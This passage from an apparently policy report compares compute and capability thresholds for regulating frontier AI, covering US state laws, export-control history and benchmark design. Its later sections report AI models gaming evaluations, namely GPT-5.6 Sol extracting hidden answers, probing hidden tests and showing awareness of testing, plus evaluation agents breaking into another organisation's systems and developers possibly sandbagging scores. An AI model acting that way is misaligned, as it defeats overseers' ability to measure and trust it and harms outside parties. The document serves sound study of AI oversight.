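The company's revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that already have a frontier model. But in the EU, the same model would be at five times the threshold, so the Act would presume systemic risk.

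New York's 2025 bill, by contrast, would have covered the model if the company had distilled it from a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The model would have passed the distillation rule's $5 million cost threshold, because 5 × 10^25 operations cost about $35 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

Suppose the company then improves the model with another 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the company becomes a large frontier developer in New York and Illinois, with the full set of duties. In South Korea, it would still have to meet the criteria in the notice.

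### When one jurisdiction changes its number alone

If Illinois lowered its threshold to 10^25 and nobody else did, the company in the example would have duties there before it did any further training. Moving its offices wouldn't exempt it, because, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. The company would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, or withdraw the model from Illinois. The framework and a redacted audit report would be on its website, so people in New York and California could read them too.

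Raising the number in one state alone would have much less effect. Suppose California moved to 10^27 while New York and Illinois stayed at 10^26. A large company with a model at 3 × 10^26 would no longer have to report incidents to California or send it summaries of internal risks. But it would still have to publish nearly the same documents for the other two states and pay for the Illinois audit. For anything a company has to publish, the lowest number in any large state effectively applies everywhere, so one state can extend these duties by itself. South Korea's government could relieve companies of the duties in its own law, but not of the American ones.

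Differences between the thresholds would matter most to developers whose models fall between the lowest and the highest. The leading companies' models would probably exceed them all. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so many developers could eventually fall between the thresholds. Some will be smaller companies, which are less able to keep track of several legal definitions.

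The states' numbers could easily diverge because their first reviews are due in different years. California's first recommendations are due in January 2027, New York's first report in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate and each legislature matched its number to the largest training runs at the time of its first report, Illinois's number would be 16 to 25 times as high as California's. California could revise its number in the meantime, but its Department only has to consider federal and international thresholds, not those of other states. The New York and Illinois acts don't require officials to compare numbers either. South Korea's number could change during a training run, because amending the decree can take less time than a run of two to six months.

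The states have so far moved closer together, with New York dropping its own cost tests to match California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, this should make compliance easier for large developers in several states. But the wish to stay aligned discourages any legislature from changing its number first. Companies would gain little if one state raised the number alone, and they could complain of inconsistent rules if one state lowered it. The shared 10^26 could therefore stay in force well after officials in all three states conclude it is out of date, unless the legislatures act together or Congress sets a national number that overrides theirs.

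## United States federal rules: thresholds raised, replaced and withdrawn

Congress has set no national compute threshold for AI developers, but federal officials have long used similar thresholds for computer exports. In the 1990s, a computer's speed determined whether a company needed a licence to export it to countries such as China and Russia. Officials raised the limit seven times in ten years and replaced the measure itself in 2006. The first federal threshold for AI models, by contrast, lasted less than 15 months.

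### A speed limit for exported computers

The old measure was millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, explains the calculation. An exporter worked out how fast each processing unit could do arithmetic, adjusted the result for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for all the units into one figure. Unlike training compute, MTOPS measured speed, and it reflected the hardware's theoretical capacity rather than how well it ran any particular program.

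The 1994 rule raised the limit for a "supercomputer" from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, says the United States wanted 2,000, but Japan, the other main manufacturer, would accept only 1,500. From 1996, the limit depended on the destination. About 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, made up tier 3. The table gives the general limit up to 1994 and the tier 3 limit after that. Dates up to 1996 are those of the Commerce Department's rules, and later dates are those of the President's announcements.

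| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about twofold a year, but ordinary products kept overtaking the older thresholds. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times the speed that the government had used to define a supercomputer in 1994. Training compute for the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to follow it would need to be raised even more often.

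By 2000, officials were setting the limit based on what manufacturers were about to sell. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the President set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS that August because industry expected an eight-processor machine running at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. The reasoning was that nobody could control the export of a mass-market product.

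Wider availability did not make these computers less useful to a foreign army, however. A 1998 study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of them ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August decision released. The government had lost the ability to withhold this hardware, which may be a good reason to raise a limit but does not mean that the hardware is safe.

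### What Congress received before each change

In the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, Congress required the President to submit a report justifying each change to the threshold. The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers from other countries, all potential military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The change could take effect only after a waiting period, initially six months. The House bill *HR 3680* proposed cutting this to 30 days, and in October 2000 Congress set it at 60.

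As a second safeguard, the act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even if it was below the licence limit. If the Department of Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise this notification level too, but only after the waiting period. In August 2000, he raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. For those six months, officials could still require a licence for individual sales between the two levels. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below its threshold serves a similar purpose, but the American rule required companies to tell officials which cases to review.

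GAO reviewed the President's reports and repeatedly found the same faults. In early 2000 it told Congress that it could not assess the July 1999 limits because the executive branch had justified them with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without clearly defining either. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications and did not assess how any of them affected national security. Defense officials said they lacked the resources for a new study and had relied on the one from 1998. That study states that it could not determine which countries were able to use the computers for which purposes.

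The new limits took effect anyway. Congress had given itself information and time, but it could stop a change only by passing a law. The reporting requirement did at least leave a public record that an auditor could check against specific questions. California's law on frontier models requires a yearly report on its definitions, but the report need not cover what a developer just below a proposed new threshold could do, which is roughly what Congress asked the President for.

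### How ordinary processors defeated MTOPS

The export rules applied to individual machines, but by the late 1990s a buyer could link many small machines into a cluster and run them as one. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the 28,000 MTOPS limit the President set in August 2000. The fastest mass-market processor at that time ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about eight of them, none of which needed a licence, would have reached the limit by simple addition.

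Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that building a cluster was easier than operating one, because without a manufacturer's software staff had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. But China and India had the necessary expertise, and a research centre in India had already built a cluster. Raising the limit to 70,000 would have made the rule more consistent without giving the government any control over clusters. The Commerce Department's advisers examined three other measures of a computer's speed and found that none solved the problem.

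The export rules counted the speed of one machine, although users could combine several. A training-compute threshold avoids this weakness because it counts every operation used to train a model, no matter how many chips share the work. But it has a similar weakness because it counts the operations behind one model, while developers can build on other models, for example by distillation.

MTOPS also ranked individual machines badly. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. In 1997, a group of officials, industry representatives and academics found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adds that MTOPS counted arithmetic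 on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at in order to handle sound and video. This could double their apparent scientific ability, so MTOPS rated them much like the specially built machines that mattered most for military research.

### The replacement in 2006

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. It then weights the speed according to the type of processor. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once, and most machines built around such processors were expensive special orders. The formula is:

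adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed

The result is in weighted teraflops (WT) when speeds are in trillions of operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 0.75 WT. A vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and a computer with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation, based on how the two types performed across a range of programs.

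Officials had considered alternatives to MTOPS since 1999. Counting processors would have been simpler, and a formula that included memory and connection speeds might have been more accurate. But every option either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS did. The bureau chose a measure that tracked military value better than MTOPS and was easier to calculate because it followed existing industry standards. A more accurate replacement for training compute would likewise be of little use if regulators could not obtain the inputs.

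The new formula left clusters of ordinary computers uncontrolled. The bureau chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese organisations already had such clusters on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. It concentrated instead on machines that the government could still withhold, which was a narrower aim than the original and probably a more realistic one.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) accepts that the new formula responded to its criticism of MTOPS, without judging whether it was the best choice. But officials could not document how they had chosen 0.75 over the other limits they had considered, and they had relied on the list of the 500 fastest computers, whose entries were self-reported. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would need neither a licence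 nor conditions at the new limit. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical because computing changed so quickly. GAO pointed out that the President's report did not mention this difficulty or indicate that the executive branch had asked Congress to relax the requirement.

Replacing the measure took far longer than changing the number. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but officials raised the limit six more times before they replaced MTOPS. The delay was partly because Congress had written MTOPS into the 1998 act, and partly because the 40 countries that coordinated these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement had to agree. They agreed in December 2005, the President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April.

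The next increase was slower. According to a summary of the rule in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2009 to raise the new limit, but the President's report reached Congress only on 7 February 2011. The American waiting period began with that report, fourteen months after the agreement.

Some numbers were never reconsidered. A separate control on exports to countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. In 2006, the bureau converted this to 0.00001 WT and kept it. It also found an old figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on processing licence applications, and said officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure when they raised the main limit. AI laws that use several compute numbers, such as the EU's guidelines, which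 set separate thresholds for modified models, could easily develop the same problem.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until it issued a definition, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Both thresholds counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid them by switching to integer arithmetic.

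This was a sensible way to start because the reporting duty did not have to wait for a full rulemaking, and the department could later change the numbers without a new order or an act of Congress. It could also choose different technical conditions, so officials could replace the measure as well as update it. The computer-export rules had lacked that flexibility.

The two numbers differ a thousandfold because some specialised models need very little compute. Pistillo and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took very little compute to train compared with leading language models. A general threshold low enough to cover such models would be far too broad, because more than 200 models of all kinds had passed 10^23 when they wrote. The condition on training data excluded most of them from the lower threshold.

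The condition also left gaps. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that Pistillo and colleagues discuss, produced tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons agents, in under six hours when researchers reversed its goal. MegaSyn designs small molecules and does not work mainly with biological sequences, so a model like it would presumably have fallen under the general threshold of 10^26, which it would never approach. The higher threshold would also have applied to a general-purpose model that learned a lot of biology from a small part of its training data. Any lower threshold for a particular subject needs a definition of that subject, and the definition can become outdated independently of the number.

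On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting duty permanent. Companies would have had to report their current and planned work on models above the threshold, the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave, and the measures taken to meet safety objectives. In January 2024, the bureau had also proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. That proposal mentioned pre-training compute above "a specified quantity" as one possible criterion, but left the quantity to be set later.

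President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the reporting rule was final. A further order directed agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Commerce Department had never used its power to redefine the thresholds, so we don't know how well it would have done this. The general threshold was also hardly tested. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no model that had passed 10^26, so companies would mainly have been reporting on plans while the order was in force.

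A statute would have been harder to update than Biden's order and much harder to abolish, as the export controls on high-performance computers show. In January 2001, President Clinton said that he supported ending those controls because no meaningful standard for them existed. He kept them because the 1998 act required it, and asked his successor to seek repeal. The House of Representatives rejected an attempt at repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The act also preserved a measure of computer performance that the government's own experts considered invalid.

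### A limit tied to open models

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much larger export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025. Most of it concerned how many advanced AI chips each country could buy, but it also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. These controls covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, and only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

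The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest model whose weights were openly available. Whenever a company released a stronger open model, more closed models would become exempt without the bureau having to raise the number. This was a more automatic way to apply the reasoning behind the computer limits of 2000, which was that there is little point in withholding something from a foreign buyer who can get an equally good substitute.

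The exemption could narrow the control but never extend it below 10^26 operations. Suppose power is judged by compute alone and the strongest open model had used 4 × 10^25 operations, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The exemption would have changed nothing, because closed models of that size were already below the limit. If a company then released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence, but larger ones still would.

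A model's training compute is not always a good measure of its power, however. Five days after the rule was published, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed close to OpenAI's o1 but was trained with only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. R1 would not have affected the limit if models were compared by compute, but under a comparison of ability it could have exempted every closed model that it outperformed, including any trained with more than 10^26 operations. Comparing ability fits the purpose of the exemption better, but somebody has to test the models and decide which is stronger, even when each does better on different tests.

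Tying the limit to open releases also let other developers influence American export controls. A Chinese company could have freed American models for export by openly releasing a stronger one. This is reasonable for an export control, because the release would already have removed most of the benefit of secrecy. It would be a poor rule for safety duties, because a dangerous closed model doesn't become safer when an equally dangerous open one appears. Exempting the closed model would end its testing just when the open release was spreading the danger.

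The formula never operated, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said that the requirements would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries that the rule placed in a less favoured group. These objections mainly concerned the restrictions on chips. The limit on model weights was withdrawn along with those restrictions, so its failure is not evidence against self-adjusting limits. It does show that automatic adjustment, which guards against neglect, does not protect a limit from a new administration that opposes the rule containing it.

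### Investment rules and bills in Congress

One set of federal compute thresholds survived the change of president. A Treasury Department rule that took effect on 2 January 2025 bars American investors from certain deals with Chinese companies that develop AI systems using more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Some deals involving smaller systems, above 10^23, require only a notice to the Treasury. The rule is based on a separate order from August 2023, which President Trump left in place when he revoked Order 14110. The rule places no duties on American developers and is meant to keep money and expertise from a rival country, which helps to explain why it outlasted the reporting requirements.

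Proposals in Congress would have given a threshold for developers a firmer basis. In 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King outlined a framework under which developers of models above a compute threshold would notify the government, evaluate the models and obtain a licence before release. Pistillo and colleagues also describe a proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act with several compute levels. Developers would register models at the lower levels and run benchmarks on them, but would need an approved safety plan and a permit for models at the higher levels. Using several levels reduces the effect of any one outdated number but gives officials more numbers to maintain.

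The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, returned to a single threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above it would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. If it adopted the Hawley and Blumenthal definition, the federal threshold would match those in California, New York and Illinois.

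## Capability evaluations as the trigger

Nearly all the laws and bills described so far select models by how much computation went into training them. A law could instead select them by what they can do, using capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs set tasks. It would then cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 if the model scored well enough. This would address Governor Newsom's complaint that small models can be dangerous too.

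Such a law could take three forms. It could cover any model that reaches a set score on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as science and programming. It could name a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and cover any model that has it. Or it could leave the decision to a regulator who weighs several kinds of evidence, as the European Commission does when it designates a model under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. Benchmark scores are the easiest to turn into a fixed rule, and the EU already has a detailed proposal for such a rule.

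### A score from several benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the method turns that comparison into a calculation.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number can summarise much of the difference between models. To calculate it, the researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results that varies most from model to model. They first put the benchmarks on a common scale, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. In a trial with 33 models and four benchmarks, one weighted sum accounted for 69 per cent of the variation. The table applies its weights to DeepSeek-V3's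 results, written as fractions (76.3 per cent is 0.763).

| Benchmark | Weight | DeepSeek-V3's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.27 | 0.551 | 1.802 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 2.60 | 0.763 | 1.984 |
| MATH level 5 (the hardest competition problems) | 2.30 | 0.662 | 1.523 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.98 | 0.884 | 1.750 |

The last column adds up to 7.06, and subtracting a constant of 5.25 leaves a score of about 1.81. The study's figure is 1.83 because its weights are unrounded. The regulator then picks a reference model to set the threshold. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, which puts the threshold at 0.99.

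| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Unpublished | Unknown | 0.99 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | −2.66 | No |

The benchmark score and the compute threshold give opposite results for V3 and Llama, and DeepSeek's own tests support the benchmark score. R1's score, however, is plainly wrong. The model kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer, and it came third from last. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up for R1 was broken and call the trial a proof of concept. Other entries look doubtful too. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly beat V3 on MATH level 5 by 73 per cent to 66, possibly because the researchers filled in a missing value by estimation.

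The choice of reference model matters more than the weights. Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score, but only two reach that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The study leaves this choice to the enforcement authority but suggests that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. It recommends reviewing the reference model, the benchmarks and the test instructions every six months. Because the Act's definition is relative, the required score would rise as the leading models improved, and older models would no longer meet it.

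A law that aimed at a constant level of ability could keep the same reference model. This is an advantage over a compute threshold, which officials would have to lower as training became more efficient. A model that matched GPT-4o would be covered whether its training took 10^25 operations or 10^22.

The researchers also checked how easily errors change the ranking. Random errors of about 2.5 percentage points in the results reversed the order of fewer than 2 per cent of all pairs of models, and leaving out any one benchmark reversed about 4 per cent. Those are good results for a ranking, but a law has to classify the models near its threshold correctly. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and another 1.6 points on GPQA Diamond alone would have put it over the threshold.

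These evaluations don't measure danger, and the study's claims are only about general capability. A model can be excellent at mathematics but of little use to a criminal. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* applies a similar idea to another legal category, using performance in four areas of cognition to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

### The case from industry

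Some companies would prefer evaluations to compute as the trigger. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the Commission's 2025 guidelines, calls capability evaluations the best metric because they assess a model's abilities directly. It makes the usual objections to compute thresholds and adds that a company modifying someone else's model may not know how much compute was used to train the original. That company could still test the modified model, so with evaluations as the trigger, its duties would not depend on what the original developer has published.

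The submission concedes that benchmarks do not yet offer legal certainty, because they quickly become outdated as models improve and nobody has standardised the methods. It therefore asks for a capability test as an optional alternative, and for raising the compute threshold to 10^26 in the meantime.

If companies could choose between a capability test and the compute threshold, the test could exempt models from the law but never bring new ones under it. A company with a large but mediocre model would choose the test, and a company with a small but excellent model would choose the compute threshold. The option would therefore correct the threshold's less serious mistake, which is covering harmless models, but would still miss dangerous models trained with little compute, which is the more serious one.

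The submission also proposes loosening a test in the draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The draft exempted a modified model from some safety work if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on any leading general benchmark. Under the proposal, it would have to score no higher in only a majority of categories. The submission lists six examples of these, including reasoning, autonomy and software engineering. A modified model could then be better than the original at autonomous work and software engineering and still meet this condition, although it would also have to meet the draft's others.

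### Thresholds that developers already apply

The leading developers already classify their models by dangerous abilities. OpenAI does so under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

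On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the designation, its first at that level, on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened safeguards, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

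Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement that no score could have settled.

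Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons of catastrophic potential and use them. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the world-class specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks later, treats that model the same way.

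Such a finding depends heavily on interpretation, as the evidence on Mythos 5.1 shows. The model passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on two long virology tasks and scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts average 0.22. In a third kind of test, it had to design DNA that would evade the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the CB-1 line, and therefore treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had.

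In one exercise for CB-2, five biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered disease, with help from the model and from experts in using it. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic nevertheless decided that CB-2 did not apply, because the model rarely produced new ideas, was poor at assessing strategy and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. A more cautious regulator might have weighed the exercise differently.

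These thresholds have consequences, so companies can evidently base their safety work on them. But the same company defines the threshold, chooses the tests, makes the decision and can change the threshold later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research among the changes to its policy. An update may well be an improvement, but a law could not leave the definition to the companies it regulates.

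A law would also have to specify which version of a model to test. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers and Fable 5.1, a more restricted product with the same parameters, to everyone else. If regulators tested the restricted product, a company could take its model out of the regulated class by adding a filter, and the model would be regulated again once the filter was switched off. Testing the unrestricted model avoids this problem but usually requires the company's cooperation.

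### One model on both sides of a limit

A model's time horizon, one of the more intuitive measures of ability, is the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Researchers estimate it by giving the model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A law could, for example, cover every model with a time horizon above 16 hours, or about two working days.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it included attacks in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

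| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Above 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so the two higher estimates are far longer than any task in the test.

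A legislature could get a single result by adopting METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for a law about useful ability, since a model that cheats has not done the task, but less sense for a law about cyberattacks, because finding a hole in the test environment is close to the ability the law is meant to address.

Even with that rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 16-hour limit. The law would have to specify whether a model qualifies when the central estimate passes the limit or as soon as the upper end does. Cheating was not the only reason the interval was so wide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, nearly a factor of five. Estimates of training compute, by comparison, are usually within a factor of two.

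METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A law that relied only on the number would have had no such fallback when the number failed.

### How long a benchmark lasts

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. By September 2026, 14 months after the original release, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

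California's procedure for changing its definition of a frontier model takes about a year from the Department of Technology's report to the new law. A benchmark that was new at the time of the report could be close to useless by the time the definition took effect. The EU's delegated acts are faster, but drafting and objections still take at least a few months.

A saturated test, on which all the top models score 98 per cent, cannot show which of them lead, so it is little use to a law meant to identify the leaders. The same test still works for a law that covers every model above a fixed level of ability, because it still separates models below that level, at 30 per cent for example, from those at 98.

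Benchmark errors and leaked answers harm both kinds of law. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, is one of six benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested for the EU in a study presented by the JRC in October 2025 (JRC, 2025). The following February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these (82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set of 500) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A company's model could therefore have fallen short of a legal threshold because the tests rejected its correct solutions, or passed it because the model had memorised the answers.

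According to the study, a second benchmark in the basket, HumanEval, may already have been saturated by May 2025. The study proposes removing a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. That rule seems too lenient, because it would have kept FrontierMath Tier 4 in the basket even though Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it.

Tests for dangerous abilities can also stop being useful. Anthropic called a result on political manipulation by Mythos 5.1 inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated. It also plans to drop its DNA-screening test because the results may be weak evidence of whether a design would work. In July 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on impressions instead.

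This suggests that a statute should describe the ability that triggers its requirements and let an agency choose the tests and replace them by notice. The agency would then in effect decide which companies the law covers, a power that California's legislature removed from SB 53.

### Testing to find out whether testing is required

A developer can tell from its own plans whether a law with a compute threshold applies, but with a capability threshold it has to test the model first. This is circular if the law's main duty is to test dangerous models, because the developer has to test a model to find out whether testing is required. A legislature can avoid the problem by requiring every developer to test, which burdens thousands of harmless projects, or by covering only models with known test results, which gives developers a reason not to test.

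The burden of evaluation depends on the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too burdensome if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks within those limits would cost at most about $6,000 and take one person up to 18 days. That is small compared with the roughly $700,000 that 10^24 training operations cost at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, although it might still matter to a university group.

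Dangerous-ability tests are much more demanding. Anthropic's portfolio for Mythos 5.1 included panels of specialists in chemical and biological defence, the 16-hour exercise, and a biological design task with results from 57 skilled people for comparison. Few small developers could arrange this, and there may not be enough specialists for every developer that needs them. The tests can also cause harm. OpenAI reports that agents running a cyber evaluation broke into another organisation's systems, and that it then paused some of its training for two weeks. A law requiring hundreds of developers to run such evaluations would have to ensure that each developer could contain them.

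Results also depend heavily on how the test is set up. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and for its purposes they are, but a legal threshold of 0.57 would have covered only Opus 5 before the update and only Mythos 5 after it. Refusals can also lower a score, and extra reasoning time can raise it.

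A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to want low scores. It could train the model to fail particular questions, or test it with poor instructions and too few tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that customers read the same benchmarks, so a low score loses sales. This is persuasive for mathematics and programming, but customers won't mind that a model is bad at designing pathogens, so commercial pressure can't keep a company honest about the abilities that matter most. The study's other remedies are a ban on training on the test questions, statistical checks, reports from whistleblowers, and a rule that the regulator's score prevails if it is higher than the company's and was obtained by the same method.

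A model's behaviour may also make an evaluation inaccurate, even if its developer wants an accurate result. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment and had substantial awareness of its situation. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently during it.

### Two stages, safe harbours and outside evaluators

Defenders of compute thresholds have long proposed a two-stage design in which compute selects the models to test and the results decide which duties remain. Companies have also used this design. In 2025, Anthropic needed to run a full new assessment of Claude Opus 4.1 only if the model was notably more capable than its predecessor, meaning a gain equivalent to at least four times the compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The model met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only voluntary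 tests. The six-month condition is useful because it makes a developer reassess a model that has improved with little extra training.

Using two stages avoids this circularity, since every developer knows from its compute whether it has to test. But the second stage can only examine models that pass the first filter. With a filter at 10^25, nobody would have had to test DeepSeek-V3. With a filter at 10^24, DeepSeek would have had to run the benchmarks, and V3 would have gone on to the dangerous-ability tests. The lower filter would catch many more models, but most would need only a few cheap tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues also design their tests in steps to limit expensive testing. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and only models that also did well enough in science and mathematics would take the expensive tests of practical work.

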